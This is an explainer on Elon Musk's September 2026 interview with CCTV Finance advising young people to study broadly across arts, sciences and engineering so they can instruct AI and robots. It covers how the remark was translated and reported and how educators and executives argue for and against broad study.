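# Elon Musk's September 2026 advice to study arts, sciences and engineering for a future with AI

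## What Musk said, and how it was reported

In September 2026 Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, advised young people to study as widely as they can across the arts, sciences and engineering, so that they will know what to ask of artificial intelligence (AI) and robots. He spoke to CCTV Finance, the business channel of China's state broadcaster. Earlier in the conversation he had said he doubted that money will matter in the future, and English-language reports presented the two remarks together.

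People have long disagreed about whether education should be broad, covering the arts, sciences and engineering, or specialised in one field or occupation. Musk favoured breadth, but for a fairly new reason. He thinks wide knowledge helps a person give instructions to machines.

Musk runs Tesla, which makes electric cars and is developing a robot, Optimus, and SpaceX, which builds rockets. He also founded xAI, which develops the Grok AI models, and co-founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants. So he sells, or hopes to sell, the machines he was telling young people to prepare for. Preston Fore (2026) noted in *Elon Musk says money might 'not even matter' in the future*, published in the American magazine *Fortune*, that Musk's $1 trillion pay package at Tesla includes a goal of delivering a million humanoid robots.

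### The interview and its release

CCTV Finance (央视财经, 2026), part of the state-owned China Media Group, published the first written excerpts on Wednesday 23 September and gave that day as the date of the interview. The interview probably took place on an earlier day, because Yicai, a business news service, had already published the education advice by 09:37 Beijing time on the 23rd, when it was still the evening of the 22nd in the United States.

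Most of the world's press did not treat the education advice as the main story on 23 September. The interview came shortly before Xi Jinping, China's president, was due to meet Donald Trump that Thursday, and Musk was due at the White House state dinner for Xi the same day. AsiaOne's *Musk praises Xi as great leader in interview with Chinese state television* (2026), which draws on Reuters, focuses on the praise, with some lines on Tesla's Shanghai factory and nothing on what to study.

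The full video and a Chinese transcript followed at the end of the week. Fore gives the release date as Saturday the 26th, while IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Money Might 'Not Even Matter'* (2026) gives the 25th. Time zones may explain the difference. China Media Group's Korean-language service posted its item on the interview, CRI's *중앙방송총국, 머스크 단독 인터뷰…중국 시장·인공지능 등 주요 현안 거론* (2026), at 05:37 Beijing time on the 26th, when it was still Friday evening in London and afternoon in New York. By 09:55 that Saturday, the Chinese news site Guangming had reposted the full text from CCTV Finance (央视财经, 2026).

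The conversation opens with Xi and the Shanghai factory, moves through Grok, Chinese AI models, electricity supply, robots, rockets and brain implants, and closes with travel tips for China. The exchange about young people comes just before the travel tips.

### The question and the answer

The interviewer asked Musk what advice or predictions he had for young people in the age of AI, and how they could realise their own worth and avoid being left behind amid such upheaval.

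Musk took this as a question about schooling. In the English that Fore quotes, he recommended "as broad-based education as possible", one that "includes arts and sciences, engineering", and summed it up as "wide-general knowledge". He said that before people can know what to ask robots for, "you need to be able to formulate the question", and that a person with "the broadest possible general knowledge" will do that better. He used the industry term for this skill, "prompt engineering", and explained that "you've got to convey your wishes to the robot".

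Musk warned that the next part would sound crazy. In the transcript from CCTV Finance (央视财经, 2026), he then said that there would be vast numbers of robots and AI systems, and that AI would be eager to receive people's requests of every kind and able to carry them out at once.

That is his whole answer, which fills two short paragraphs in Chinese. Musk did not mention universities, degrees or careers. He did not say how much of each field a student needs, or at what age. He also did not return to the second half of the question, about a young person's worth, unless he meant that being good at asking questions will give people their value.

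A *prompt* is the instruction or question a person gives an AI system, usually in ordinary written language. Someone who types "tell me about the Black Death" into a chatbot will get a general essay. Someone who asks why English labourers' wages rose after it, in 300 words for a twelve-year-old, will get something narrower and probably more useful. Only a person who already knows that wages rose is likely to ask the second question, which is roughly what Musk means by the value of wide knowledge. *Prompt engineering* is the practice of wording and structuring prompts to get better results. Fore says the skill became popular when chatbots such as ChatGPT arrived and users noticed that phrasing affected the quality of the reply. He adds that AI systems have since become better at understanding ordinary language, so careful wording matters less than it did.

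An *AI agent* carries out a multi-step task on its own, whereas a chatbot replies and then waits for the next message. For example, a person can tell an agent to arrange a trip within a budget, and it looks up trains, compares prices and fills in the booking forms. Musk mentioned agents earlier in the interview, when he predicted that one person would direct hundreds or thousands of robots and digital agents together.

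Tesla's Optimus is a *humanoid robot*, built in a roughly human shape so that it can do physical work that people do. The CCTV crew played rock-paper-scissors against it before the interview. The interviewer said they won the first two rounds and lost the rest.

### From English into Chinese

Musk gave the advice in English, but most of his first audience received it in Chinese. The wording changed in translation, and again between the excerpts and the full transcript.

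| | Musk's English, in Fore | Excerpts of 23 September, CCTV Finance | Transcript of 26 September, CCTV Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to study | "arts and sciences, engineering" | humanities and arts, science and engineering | arts, science, engineering |
| What the knowledge is for | "to know what to ask the robots for" | to give robots orders | to know how to make requests of robots |
| Money | "it's not clear to me that money will even matter" | no mention | the significance of money will fade |

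The most important change is in the second row. In English, Musk talked about knowing *what* to ask for, which requires ideas about what is worth doing. The Chinese versions changed this to knowing *how* to ask, or to giving orders, which is closer to technique. The two abilities may not remain equally useful, because a machine could become very good at interpreting badly worded requests and still be no help to a person who has no idea what to request.

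The first row is less clear-cut. "Arts and sciences" is a set phrase in American universities, where it covers history, literature and philosophy as well as painting and music. The transcript uses *yishu*, which normally means the fine arts. The excerpts add the word for the humanities, so they are probably closer to what an American listener would have understood.

Both Chinese versions use *tongshi* for "general knowledge". In Chinese universities, this is the usual term for general education, the part of a degree that students take outside their main subject. CCTV Finance also stated in a heading above the answer that general education matters more in the AI age. Musk had not compared the present with any earlier time or mentioned any part of a degree. A Chinese reader could easily think he was endorsing a particular kind of university course, when he had only recommended knowing about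 many things.

Musk said he was unsure whether money would matter, but in the transcript he predicts that its significance will fade. That version is firmer because it is a prediction, but also milder because money could lose significance and still matter a good deal.

### What the coverage did with it

In China the early headlines were about asking questions. The 09:37 item, Yicai's *马斯克谈AI时代核心竞争力* (第一财经, 2026), was headlined "Musk on core competitiveness in the AI age", followed by his point that the most important thing in future is being able to ask questions. Phoenix Tech's *马斯克谈AI时代核心竞争力* (凤凰网科技, 2026) used nearly the same words two hours later. In Hong Kong, Now Finance's *【央視專訪】馬斯克:AI時代最緊要「識提問」* (Now財經台, 2026) made the same point in Cantonese.

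Musk recommended learning widely in order to ask better questions. The headlines made asking questions the main lesson, and the advice to learn widely appeared lower down, in the text. Musk did not rank asking questions above everything else, and "core competitiveness" is not his phrase. The closest he comes in the transcript is saying that the key is to tell the robot clearly what you want, but he was talking about how to deal with robots, not about what matters most in life or work.

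Social media went further. On 24 September, Sina Finance's *马斯克提醒要学会提问AI* (新浪财经, 2026) carried the advice under several hashtags. One translates as "Musk reminds people to learn to ask AI", which is a fair summary. Another translates as "Musk on how hard AI prompts are to write", but he hadn't discussed that.

Money was missing from these early reports because the written excerpts didn't mention it. The excerpts ended with the education advice, under a heading that was easy to turn into a headline: the wider your knowledge, the better you are at asking. Not every Chinese outlet led with that advice. Liu, Xia and colleagues (刘, 夏, 2026) published the same excerpts through the *Global Times* newspaper's app as *马斯克：特斯拉上海超级工厂的成功，靠的是中国团队，团队人才济济、勤恳可靠*, a headline that credits the Shanghai factory's success to its Chinese team. The newspaper's English edition also led with the factory, in *Musk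 calls Tesla's Shanghai Gigafactory a gem, credits Chinese team for success* (Global Times, 2026), and left out the study advice. The factory has built over 45 per cent of all the cars Tesla has ever made, so it was a reasonable subject to lead with.

Only Phoenix Tech also reported, below the advice, an earlier forecast by Musk that AI will do all digital work by itself by the end of 2027, and that its programming may reach "Stockfish level" as early as next year. (Stockfish is a chess program that no human player can beat.) The forecast is somewhat at odds with the advice, since a student who believes it has reason to wonder how long people will be needed to write prompts.

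The English-language reports of the education advice came after the full video and led with money. In *Fortune*'s headline, Musk says money might "not even matter" but tells "Gen Z" to study arts, sciences and engineering. Three parts of this framing came from the magazine, not from Musk.

*Fortune* added the label "Gen Z", which usually refers to people born between about 1997 and 2012. The interviewer asked about young people, and Musk mentioned no age group in his answer.

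The headline also slightly misquotes Musk. He said it was not clear to him that money would even matter, but the headline attaches "not" to "matter" inside quotation marks, creating a phrase he did not use. The word "might" before it restores much of the doubt, so readers still get roughly the right idea. Fore also gives the full sentence in the body of the article.

The "but" in the headline sets the two remarks against each other, which Musk had not done. He made the remark about money while describing daily life in a world with a billion humanoid robots, and the conversation covered satellites, Mars and brain implants before it reached education. Still, the contrast has some basis. If money stops mattering, people lose the usual reason for choosing a course of study with a career in mind, and Musk did not say what should replace it.

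A fourth addition, a warning against specialising too early, is easier to miss and matters more for judging the advice. Fore introduces Musk's words by telling readers not to narrow their education too early, and IBTimes UK has him urging the young to study broadly "rather than specialise too early". Neither the English quotations nor the Chinese transcript contains this warning. It is a natural inference from "as broad-based education as possible", and perhaps Musk would agree with it. But a student who takes a demanding degree in one subject and reads widely in the evenings could also claim to be following what he said.

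### Did he say it to Peter Diamandis as well?

One report points to a second occasion. Jay Hilotin's *Elon Musk* (2026), published in the Dubai newspaper *Gulf News*, covers a White House meeting on AI that Musk attended on 29 September. Hilotin recalls a 2026 discussion between Musk and Peter Diamandis, the American entrepreneur who founded the XPRIZE competitions. In the next sentence, he writes that Musk advises young people to have the broadest education possible, embrace both the arts and "hard-core sciences", and know what to ask AI and robots to do. He puts no quotation marks around the advice and names no source for it, but a reader would naturally assume that Musk gave it to Diamandis.

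There is little to support that. Musk spoke with Diamandis more than once in 2026. According to one listener's notes on their podcast conversation, *Elon Musk on AGI Timeline, US vs China, Job Markets, Clean Energy*, he said something rather different about education. He said it is unclear why anyone would go to college now "unless it's for the social experience", and that AI can be an endlessly patient personal teacher. A summary by the brokerage platform Longport of his appearance at Diamandis's Abundance Summit on 11 March includes his prediction that currency will lose its importance, but no advice on what to study.

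Neither of these is a full transcript, so they cannot rule it out, and the phrase "hard-core sciences" does not appear in Fore's or CCTV Finance's report of the CCTV interview. But the rest of Hilotin's summary, which appeared two days after Fore's article, closely follows the CCTV answer, including the order of its points. Hilotin was most likely paraphrasing the Chinese interview and put the sentence in a misleading place.

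## Musk's reasoning and his earlier advice

Musk spent only a few sentences on why young people should study widely, but much of the interview described the future he was preparing them for. Together, his remarks amount to an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. Machines will do most of the work that people do now.
2. They will do what people ask them to do.
3. People will get good results only if they can formulate good requests.
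4. Machines will not fully make up for what a person fails to ask.
5. Wider knowledge makes a person better at formulating requests.
6. For this purpose, learning about a new field helps more than learning more about a familiar one.
7. So young people should study as widely as they can.

Musk said most of this himself. In the transcript from CCTV Finance (央视财经), he predicts that robots will look after elderly parents, mind and tutor children, and do all kinds of other work. The steps about formulating requests and wide knowledge are close to his own words. But he did not say that machines will be unable to make up for a poor request or that breadth helps more than depth, and the argument depends on both. If a robot could work out what its owner would have wanted, people who ask badly would do as well as people who ask well. If depth helped as much as breadth, the argument would show only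 that knowledge is useful, including an engineer's knowledge of engineering.

Two remarks Musk made in November 2025, on the podcast of the Indian stockbroker and investor Nikhil Kamath, help explain his advice. According to the transcript in The Singju Post (2025), he said of the coming age of robots that "if you can think of it, you can have it". In such a world people would lack only the things they never thought of, and it is hard to think of something you have never come across. He also said that he could not build a spaceship alone, because a lifetime is too short to learn every area of expertise involved. Rocket companies now solve this problem by employing specialists. If machines become the specialists, the person in charge may gain more from knowing a little about every field than from mastering one. Musk did not draw this conclusion himself, but it is probably the best reason to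 study broadly.

Musk qualified this argument, telling CCTV Finance that he was describing a good outcome, which he considered 90 per cent likely, and that there was a 10 per cent risk of people being replaced. Even in the good outcome, he expects robots to finish everything people can think of and then start on other work of their own, so people's requests would guide them only up to a point.

### A thousand robots and 100 bits per second

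If one person directs hundreds or thousands of robots and AI agents, as Musk predicts, good instructions will matter more, because a single bad one could waste the whole group's work. Another remark he made, while explaining Neuralink's brain implants, suggests why good instructions will be hard to give.

He said people put out information at no more than about 100 bits per second. (One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question.) They take it in much faster, mainly through their eyes, at perhaps one million or a few million bits per second, though he said this figure is disputed. Computers exchange trillions of bits per second. If a person put out 100 bits per second for a full 40-hour week, one computer could send the entire output to another in about 14 millionths of a second.

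Musk did not connect this with education, but it suggests a reason to study widely. Someone who divides 100 bits per second among a thousand robots can give each of them one yes-or-no decision every ten seconds. That leaves no time for long explanations, so each word has to convey a lot. Musk told Kamath that a large vocabulary allows "higher bandwidth communication", because a single word can replace a sentence. He was praising the English language, but technical terms work the same way. The word "cantilever", for example, can replace a description of a floor that is fixed at one end and unsupported at the other. People who study many fields learn more of these terms.

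The same figures also support a different conclusion. If people take in information at least ten thousand times faster than they put it out, it may be more efficient for the machine to supply most of it. A robot crew could show its client a thousand designs, and she would need only ten bits to pick one. She would have to recognise a good design, which is easier than describing one from scratch.

Musk's own remedy, which he has wanted for years, is a faster connection between brains and computers. In Y Combinator's *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future*, an interview with Sam Altman, now the chief executive of OpenAI, he described phones and computers as a digital extension of the self and complained that their link to the brain was far too slow. If Neuralink's implants succeed, using few words will matter less, but people will still have to think of what to ask for.

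### Asking a robot crew for a house

Fore quotes Musk's extravagant example of a request: "if you want a castle, robots will build you a castle". An ordinary house is a better test of the argument. Suppose a woman owns a sloping plot at the edge of a town and can use a robot crew that can build anything safe and legal. She asks for a three-bedroom house.

With that, the crew can test the soil, size the beams, plan the drains and look up the local rules, and she doesn't need to know anything about them. It will have to ask her some things, such as how many people will live there and whether any of them has trouble with stairs. But a client who knew more might have asked for a different house.

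| A request she could make | What she would have to know first | What the crew could ask her instead |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations strong enough for another storey in ten years' time | Structural engineering: the foundations carry everything above them, and strengthening them later is expensive | Whether she may need more room one day |
| Rooms arranged around a courtyard | History of architecture: builders in ancient Rome and old Beijing used courtyards to get light and air without losing privacy | Whether she would like to sit outside without being seen |
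| An application to build closer to the boundary than the rules allow | Building law: some authorities grant exceptions if the owner applies for them | Whether she would accept a delay in order to have a bigger kitchen |

She can answer all the questions in the right-hand column without having studied anything, because they are about her own life. A crew that asked them would end up with most of what a well-informed client would have requested. Her ignorance of engineering and law does her very little harm if the crew knows both and asks good questions, so the example is less favourable to Musk than it first appears.

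Wide knowledge still helps her in two ways. The crew could ask thousands of questions, and she will not sit through them all, so if she can say at once what matters to her, she depends less on the crew's guess about what to raise. Knowledge can also give her wishes she would not otherwise have. She cannot want a front like those of Palladio's villas in northern Italy until she has seen one, so no question about her daily routine would reveal that wish. This is the strongest reason in the example for including the arts in Musk's list.

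The crew could show her pictures of the villas, and she might fall in love with them that afternoon. Musk thinks AI makes an excellent teacher. If it can teach her about Palladio when she wants a house, he needs to explain why she should have studied architecture at nineteen. Perhaps people look for something better only if they already suspect it exists. But a little exposure may be enough to make them suspect it, while he recommended "the broadest possible" knowledge.

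### His earlier advice

Musk has long had a low opinion of degrees. In an older recording, transcribed in GoTranscript's *Elon Musk on Education* (2024), he says that nobody needs a college degree, or even to have finished high school. He grants that graduating from a great university may be a sign of ability, but points out that Bill Gates, Larry Ellison and Steve Jobs never graduated from college and that anyone would have wanted to hire them. In *Elon Musk thinks college is 'basically for fun'*, Fore (2026) contrasts this view with that of Valerie Capers Workman, a former head of personnel at Tesla, who tells young people that a liberal arts degree is more valuable than ever.

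But he has always been in favour of learning. In an often-repeated answer quoted on the blog Farnam Street, he said that most people could learn far more than they think. He compared knowledge to a tree and told people to understand the trunk and big branches before the leaves, or the leaves would have nothing to hang on to. The blog's founder also published a version in *TIME* magazine, *Elon Musk on How to Build Knowledge* (Parrish, 2015), so the advice is at least eleven years old. It is about the order in which to learn things, so a student could follow it within one subject or across many.

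The clearest precursor to Musk's CCTV answer is from December 2021, when the American podcaster Lex Fridman asked him what he would say to people in high school or college. Musk told them to read many books, develop good general knowledge and talk to people in different occupations. He had read through an encyclopedia as a boy, and he recommended a condensed one, saying they could skip the dull entries.

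Musk's reason in 2021 was different from the one he gave in 2026. He said that people can't know what interests them until they have looked around, and that they should then find work they both enjoy and are good at. Breadth was a way to choose a direction, so someone who read widely at sixteen and then spent her career in metallurgy would have followed his advice. In the CCTV interview, he didn't mention choosing a direction later.

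The 2021 advice also had a moral purpose. Musk said "Try to be useful", as quoted from the video in Musk Wiki's *Lex Fridman #252 (2021)*, and asked young people whether they were contributing more than they consumed. In the same conversation he predicted that robots would make work optional, but he did not mention this in his advice.

In 2021 Musk, who has degrees in physics and economics, singled out physics and urged young people to apply its mental tools to the rest of life. He meant, above all, reasoning from first principles: reducing a problem to the facts one is surest of and building up from there. Another tool is to imagine a quantity at an extreme. If a product would still be expensive at a million units a year, he argued, then low volume is not the reason for its price and the design must be at fault. Because such tools work in many fields, a person can get some of the benefits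 of breadth from learning one subject. In the CCTV answer he did not single out physics, which he presumably included under science, and he named the arts as well.

In a May 2024 talk reported by Hetzner (2024) in *Elon Musk blasts obsolete education system for failing to reach kids*, Musk said that pupils should take an engine apart and learn what tools are for as they go. He complained that schools offer "a course on screwdrivers and a course on wrenches", and that children forget what they learn because they cannot see the point of it. This is a problem for the CCTV advice if following it means collecting knowledge for years in case a robot someday needs instructions. The two fit together better if students learn broadly through projects, such as building a small house, which would teach some engineering, history and law.

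By late 2025, when he spoke to Kamath, Musk was recommending broad study while doubting the value of education. He said people might go to college for social reasons, but the skills they learned there would probably be unnecessary in a "post work society". When Kamath asked whether college was too general, Musk replied that anyone who did go should learn as much as possible "across a wide range of subjects". This is nearly the same as the CCTV advice ten months later. He may even have used the same phrase, since the transcript has him recommending "the Austin sciences", which looks like a mishearing of "arts and sciences". He did not explain how studying many subjects would help if the skills were unnecessary.

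He was harsher about college in his conversation with Peter Diamandis, released on 6 January 2026. Besides the remark about going only for the social experience, he said that his own children at college admit they could learn just as much independently, according to the transcript in The Singju Post (2026). He also doubted the value of advanced specialisation, saying that most doctorates add a leaf to the tree of knowledge, though "not necessarily a useful leaf". He had put off his own doctorate at Stanford within days of starting. He did say that pupils with an AI teacher would still have to supply their own curiosity.

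Two months later, in a conversation about Tesla's factory near Berlin, he advised young people to learn all they could, read plenty of books and try many things. He had just predicted that work would be optional within ten years, but he again gave no reason related to AI. Muskwords (2026) transcribed the conversation from a compilation video.

For years, Musk had told people to know a little about everything, and had also predicted that machines would do the work. In the CCTV interview he connected the two for the first time, saying that wide knowledge lets a person instruct the machines. His scepticism about college does not contradict this advice, since he recommended a broad education but did not say where to get it.

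Musk took this reason partly from an old favourite, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, which he cited in both the Fridman and Kamath interviews. In Douglas Adams's comic novel, a giant computer works out that the answer to life is 42, and nobody knows what the question was. Musk concludes that "the hard part is the question, not the answer". But in those interviews he was talking about understanding the universe, and he thought finding the right questions would take a great many minds. In 2021 he included "silicon consciousness" among those minds. On that view, machines will help to decide what is worth asking, whereas his advice to students leaves that task to people.

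### The forecast for the end of 2027

Phoenix Tech reported Musk's forecast that AI would do all digital work by the end of 2027, but did not say where or when he made it. It said he expects a leap in engineering and other digital fields within 12 to 18 months, after which human programmers will have no advantage over AI. A student who began a four-year degree in September 2026 would graduate in 2030, more than two years after the forecast date.

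If the advice is about careers, the two are hard to reconcile. Writing instructions for software agents is digital work, so an AI that does all digital work will do that too. Musk told Diamandis that "computer" was once a job, and that whole buildings of people did calculations that one laptop can now do. He then asked, "Would you want even one cell in your spreadsheet to be manually calculated?" He concluded that companies run entirely by AI will demolish the rest. An employee who writes prompts between AI systems looks very much like a manually calculated cell.

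Musk told Diamandis that office jobs will go first, because AI can handle information before there are enough robots to handle physical objects. People might therefore direct robots for some years after they have stopped directing software. But deciding what a robot should do next mostly involves handling information, so it is not clear why AI would take over that part of the job any later.

The advice and the forecast fit together much better if the person asking is a customer. Nobody has to tell Stockfish, the chess program, what to aim for, because the rules of chess define winning. No such rules define a good house, and an AI that programmed as well as Stockfish plays chess would still have to find out what its users wanted the program to do. The woman with the sloping plot would still be the client even if AI took every job in architecture. Musk's phrase about conveying "your wishes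 to the robot" suits her better than it suits an employee.

As career advice, Musk's answer depends heavily on when the age of abundance arrives, because the sooner it comes, the less a student loses by not training for a profession. He told Kamath in November 2025 that work would be optional in less than 20 years, perhaps in 10 or 15, and by March 2026 he was saying 10 years or less. But Fore notes that Musk has repeatedly pushed back the date he predicts for this abundance.

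Medicine shows how much a student could lose if AI advances more slowly than Musk expects. *Fortune* (2026) reported that in January Musk predicted robots would overtake surgeons within three years, and said it takes a "super long time to learn to be a good doctor". An 18-year-old who believed him would have little reason to start medical school. If robots took ten years longer than he predicted, she would be past 30 before they overtook surgeons, and would have had to earn a living some other way until then.

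## The case for broad study, from educators and executives

Many people agree with Musk that students should study broadly, but no educator seems to have responded to him by name, in English or Chinese, in the two months after the interview. Most of those who agree already held that view before he spoke, often for reasons different from his. Each reason favours a different set of courses.

### Combining fields

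Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, comes closest to Musk's reasoning. At a conference earlier in 2026, he said that "the really important thing is knowing the right questions to ask", along with having a sense of what might be interesting if insights from many disciplines were combined. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported the remarks in *Anthropic billionaire cofounder Jack Clark studied literature, not code* on 19 September, four days before the first excerpts from Musk's interview appeared, so Clark was not replying to Musk.

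Clark took a degree in English literature and creative writing and then worked as a journalist. He says he learned a lot about history and about the stories people tell themselves about the future, and that this turned out to be "extremely relevant for AI". His example is a good argument for studying literature but a weaker one for broad study, because his degree was in one field. The breadth came from Anthropic's founders as a group, who also include physicists and machine-learning researchers.

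Clark also advised young people to avoid "rote programming", by which he presumably meant writing routine code to someone else's specification. Xiong Zhang, a professor at Beihang University in Beijing, goes further. He told Jiang Jun (蒋隽, 2026, *熊璋：当AI能写诗、编程、读片，人应该学什么？*), in an interview published three weeks before Musk's, that schools should stop teaching children to program, because AI finishes in a minute what takes a person a day. Musk still recommended engineering, which is compatible with Clark's advice because much of engineering is not rote.

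John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, explains more clearly than Clark or Musk why AI might reward people who know several fields. In *Stripe cofounder says Gen Z will need two college majors to compete*, Burleigh (2026) quotes him as saying that someone who understands both software and marketing can now greatly improve a company's whole marketing funnel, and that "one person can do what would have taken 20 people".

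A marketing funnel is the series of steps between seeing an advertisement and buying something. Companies often keep the records of each step in a different system. A marketer who wanted to know where customers dropped out used to ask programmers for the data, wait, and ask again when she had another question. If AI can write the code, she can do all of this herself, provided she knows enough about software to realise that the records can be joined. On Collison's account, AI makes it worthwhile for one person to combine fields that companies used to combine by bringing specialists together.

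If the value of broad study lies in combining fields, the number of possible pairs rises quickly with each field added. Two fields make one pair, five make ten, and ten make 45. But in four years, a student can give two fields two years each, or ten fields less than five months each. The case for breadth therefore depends heavily on how little knowledge of a field is enough to be useful. Collison, citing the late investor Charlie Munger, thinks a working understanding of many disciplines is "not that hard" to get, because people can read the books or talk to an AI about them. His view supports breadth but weakens the case for going to university to get it. Burleigh advises taking two majors, but someone who can learn marketing from books and a chatbot may not need a second major in it.

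Two majors is also far narrower than "as broad-based education as possible". Xiao Yanghua, a computer scientist at Fudan University in Shanghai, described a similarly modest combination in *面对AI，如何成为会提问的人*, a discussion that *People's Daily* (人民日报, 2026) published three weeks after Musk's interview. He said that the people in demand will have both professional ability and the ability to apply AI. Another participant, Cao Peijie of the China National Academy of Educational Sciences, came closer to Musk's view. He said that the scarce ability is to combine a scientist's logic with the insight into people that the humanities provide, and that AI will need this insight to understand human feelings and social situations.

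Xiao has tried teaching students to ask questions. For last term's final exam in his data-mining course, each student had to write ten problems that three AI models would get wrong. Marks rose with the number of wrong answers and the strength of the models that gave them. Students first had to be able to solve their own problems. Fifty students got at least one wrong answer from an AI, and four wrote problems on which some of the models scored zero. In his view, good questioning is an advanced skill that depends on understanding, and a good problem needs clear constraints and a complete chain of reasoning, and must target a weakness in the AI.

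*People's Daily* gives no class size, so the success rate is unknown. Still, the examination is decent evidence that questioning takes knowledge. But that knowledge was of data mining, and a student who had spent the term on art history would have done badly. An examiner's question is also unusual because the examiner already has the answer, whereas someone asking a robot for a house does not.

### If AI already has the knowledge

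You Xiaoli, a professor at Soochow University in Suzhou, supports broad study but doubts Musk's main argument for it. In *人工智能时代，“博雅教育”大有可为* (尤小立, 2026), published in *China Science Daily* on 11 September, he writes that people in the age of AI will lack knowledge less than anything else, because large models command existing knowledge far better than people do. He concludes that general education, which in China has mostly meant teaching science students some humanities and humanities students some science, will suffer more than any other kind of teaching. CCTV Finance drew the opposite conclusion in its heading over Musk's answer.

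You Xiaoli wants to keep the classroom. He wants teachers to present a theory as one opinion among several and let students argue about it, so that they learn how to speak, question, object, praise and listen. His term for liberal education, *boya*, combines Chinese words for breadth and refinement. He regards breadth as a matter of technique and tools, and refinement as the purpose. Refinement, for him, includes critical thinking, moral judgement, taste and civic responsibility, which he thinks should show in how a person behaves.

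You Xiaoli's view conflicts with Musk's emphasis on "the broadest possible general knowledge". For a student with one free term, Musk's remarks suggest taking five introductory lecture courses, while You Xiaoli's suggest a single seminar in which students have to defend a position every week.

You Xiaoli may be underrating knowledge, however. People can look up almost anything, but they have to know what to look up and whether to believe what they find. AI光影社's *清华AIGE红皮书解读（2）* (2026), an explainer on a Tsinghua University programme, argues that following a historical dispute takes some knowledge of the events and the sources, and that spotting a mistake in an AI's answer also takes knowledge. You Xiaoli partly concedes this when he says that knowledge determines how far a person can see. His objection works well against courses that test recall, but not against knowing enough to notice that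 there is a question to ask, which is closer to what Musk had in mind.

A further problem for both men is that, if the aim is to learn how to question, it isn't obvious that a student needs many subjects. Xiong gives the example of a craft lesson in which pupils who repeatedly copy the same clay figure learn nothing about thinking. He says a teacher who asks them to make one unlike the model, with a livelier expression, has made them think. If children can learn to think by working with clay, they can presumably also learn it by studying only chemistry.

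You Xiaoli makes one argument for breadth that Musk did not. He argues that machine learning gives models knowledge but not refinement, so the engineers who train them will have to supply it, and he thinks engineers without a liberal education will be unable to. This is a reason for a small, influential group to study the humanities, even if everyone else could get good results from AI without knowing much.

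### Studying what machines do badly

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, thinks the humanities will be "more important than ever". She argues that AI models are already very good at science and mathematics, so people should cultivate what makes them human, including an understanding of history and of themselves. Burleigh also reports that Jaime Teevan, Microsoft's chief scientist, expects flexibility and other "metacognitive skills", or skills in managing one's own thinking, to become very important. The education experts in CBS News' *Why the liberal arts can help young Americans prepare* likewise emphasise critical thinking and communication.

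Taken strictly, Amodei's reasoning leads to a narrower education than Musk's. Musk wants students to learn engineering so that they can ask for better machines and buildings, but a student who avoided whatever AI does well would skip it. Amodei's reasoning also ties a course of study to AI's current weaknesses, which could change before the student finishes a four-year degree.

Rachel Toor teaches nonfiction writing. In *The Value of the Fine Arts in the Age of AI* (Toor, 2026), her column for the American publication *Inside Higher Ed*, she notes that chatbots will add jokes, simulate a personal touch and shape an argument if asked in the right way. They already write many of the "personal essays" on LinkedIn. She wonders what students can still get from college that their phones don't offer.

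Her starting point was a week in Crete, not anything Musk had said. In September she went on a retreat there that combined fitness training with acting lessons. She had never taken a theatre class and dreaded improvisation. When the coach put eight people in a circle and threw an imaginary ball, she wanted to leave, but she pretended to catch it and threw it back. She came home thinking that the most valuable teachers on a campus may be in the theatre department.

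Toor's story suggests a better reason for studying theatre than the claim that machines have no bodies, since Tesla is working on giving them bodies. She is uncomfortable talking to groups of people, and would remain so even if a robot spoke beautifully on her behalf. The Tsinghua explainer points out that running remained good for people after cars arrived, and that nobody thinks a runner has to beat a car. Studies of this kind keep their value however capable AI becomes, because they change the student. They neither depend on Musk's argument about instructing robots nor support it.

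### The people giving the advice

Clark, Amodei and Teevan work for companies that sell AI, as Musk does. A company whose product writes code benefits if people believe that routine programming is a poor choice of study and that those who direct AI will do best. The advice is also reassuring, which helps an industry that many young people blame for their job prospects. Collison's interest is less direct, since Stripe's business is payments.

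Anthropic, however, has not been consistently reassuring. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that two of its researchers found AI could in theory take over 94 per cent of computer and mathematical tasks, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted the loss of half of all entry-level office jobs before softening his view. Clark conceded that he saw signs of weakness in the hiring of new graduates in some industries. The executives may still be right about the liberal arts, but their agreement counts for less because they have something to sell, and their hiring records would be better evidence than their interviews.

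Professors also have an interest in promoting their own fields. Toor jokes that every good professor thinks their own discipline is the most important, and that they are all wrong because hers is. Gerald Greenberg believes the humanities and sciences need each other, as yin and yang do in Taoism. He also writes in *The Tao of 2 Cultures* (2026) that any definition of the liberal arts diminishes them. That may be true, but without a definition, their benefits are hard to check.

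The art historian Roland Betancourt argues in *Humanities Hoarding* (Betancourt, 2026) that if the arts and humanities are a luxury, the very rich have made them one by keeping what these subjects teach for themselves. He accuses technology leaders of showing off their knowledge of history and philosophy while encouraging talk that makes an English degree look ridiculous for anyone else.

Betancourt uses Musk as one of his examples. He mentions Musk's fondness for discussing the Roman Empire and his repeated attacks on Christopher Nolan's film of the *Odyssey* as historically inaccurate. Betancourt reads the attacks as an attempt to show that Musk knows Homer better than Nolan does. He was writing three weeks after Musk gave his advice on Chinese television, but these complaints concern how Musk uses the humanities in public, not that advice.

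Musk's advice to young people in China to study the arts counts against the charge that he wants to keep them for himself. But part of the accusation does fit him, because he has spent years telling people that they don't need college, where many people get their only serious teaching in literature or philosophy. Rich children will encounter Homer either way, but a student whose family owns few books may find it hard to follow the advice to "study broadly" while also believing that "college is for fun."

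Hoarding is less convincing as a general theory. Betancourt quotes Daniela Amodei's praise of the humanities and writes that this "is not the narrative they want you to hear", but Amodei gave that praise in a television interview. Rich men may also have taken up Roman history after they became rich, so their reading doesn't show that it helped them make money.

Betancourt is more useful on the 1950s, when Americans first worried about "automation" under that name. In 1954 the National Association of Manufacturers warned against turning Americans into "highly specialized cavemen woefully deficient in the arts and letters". He uses this to show that industry then wanted more humanities and not more technicians, but in the same document the manufacturers also asked schools to put greater emphasis on the electrical, mathematical and mechanical sciences. Their list was much like Musk's, but their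 reason was different. They said that life was growing more complicated and technical, and that practical education would not be enough for it.

According to You Xiaoli, liberal education in China has been concentrated for about twenty years in a few leading universities, where students selected for it tend to look down on the rest. Ordinary universities offer thin versions that students take for easy credits. He hopes AI will help, because a university with few specialists could use it to teach across the arts and sciences.

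### What universities are building

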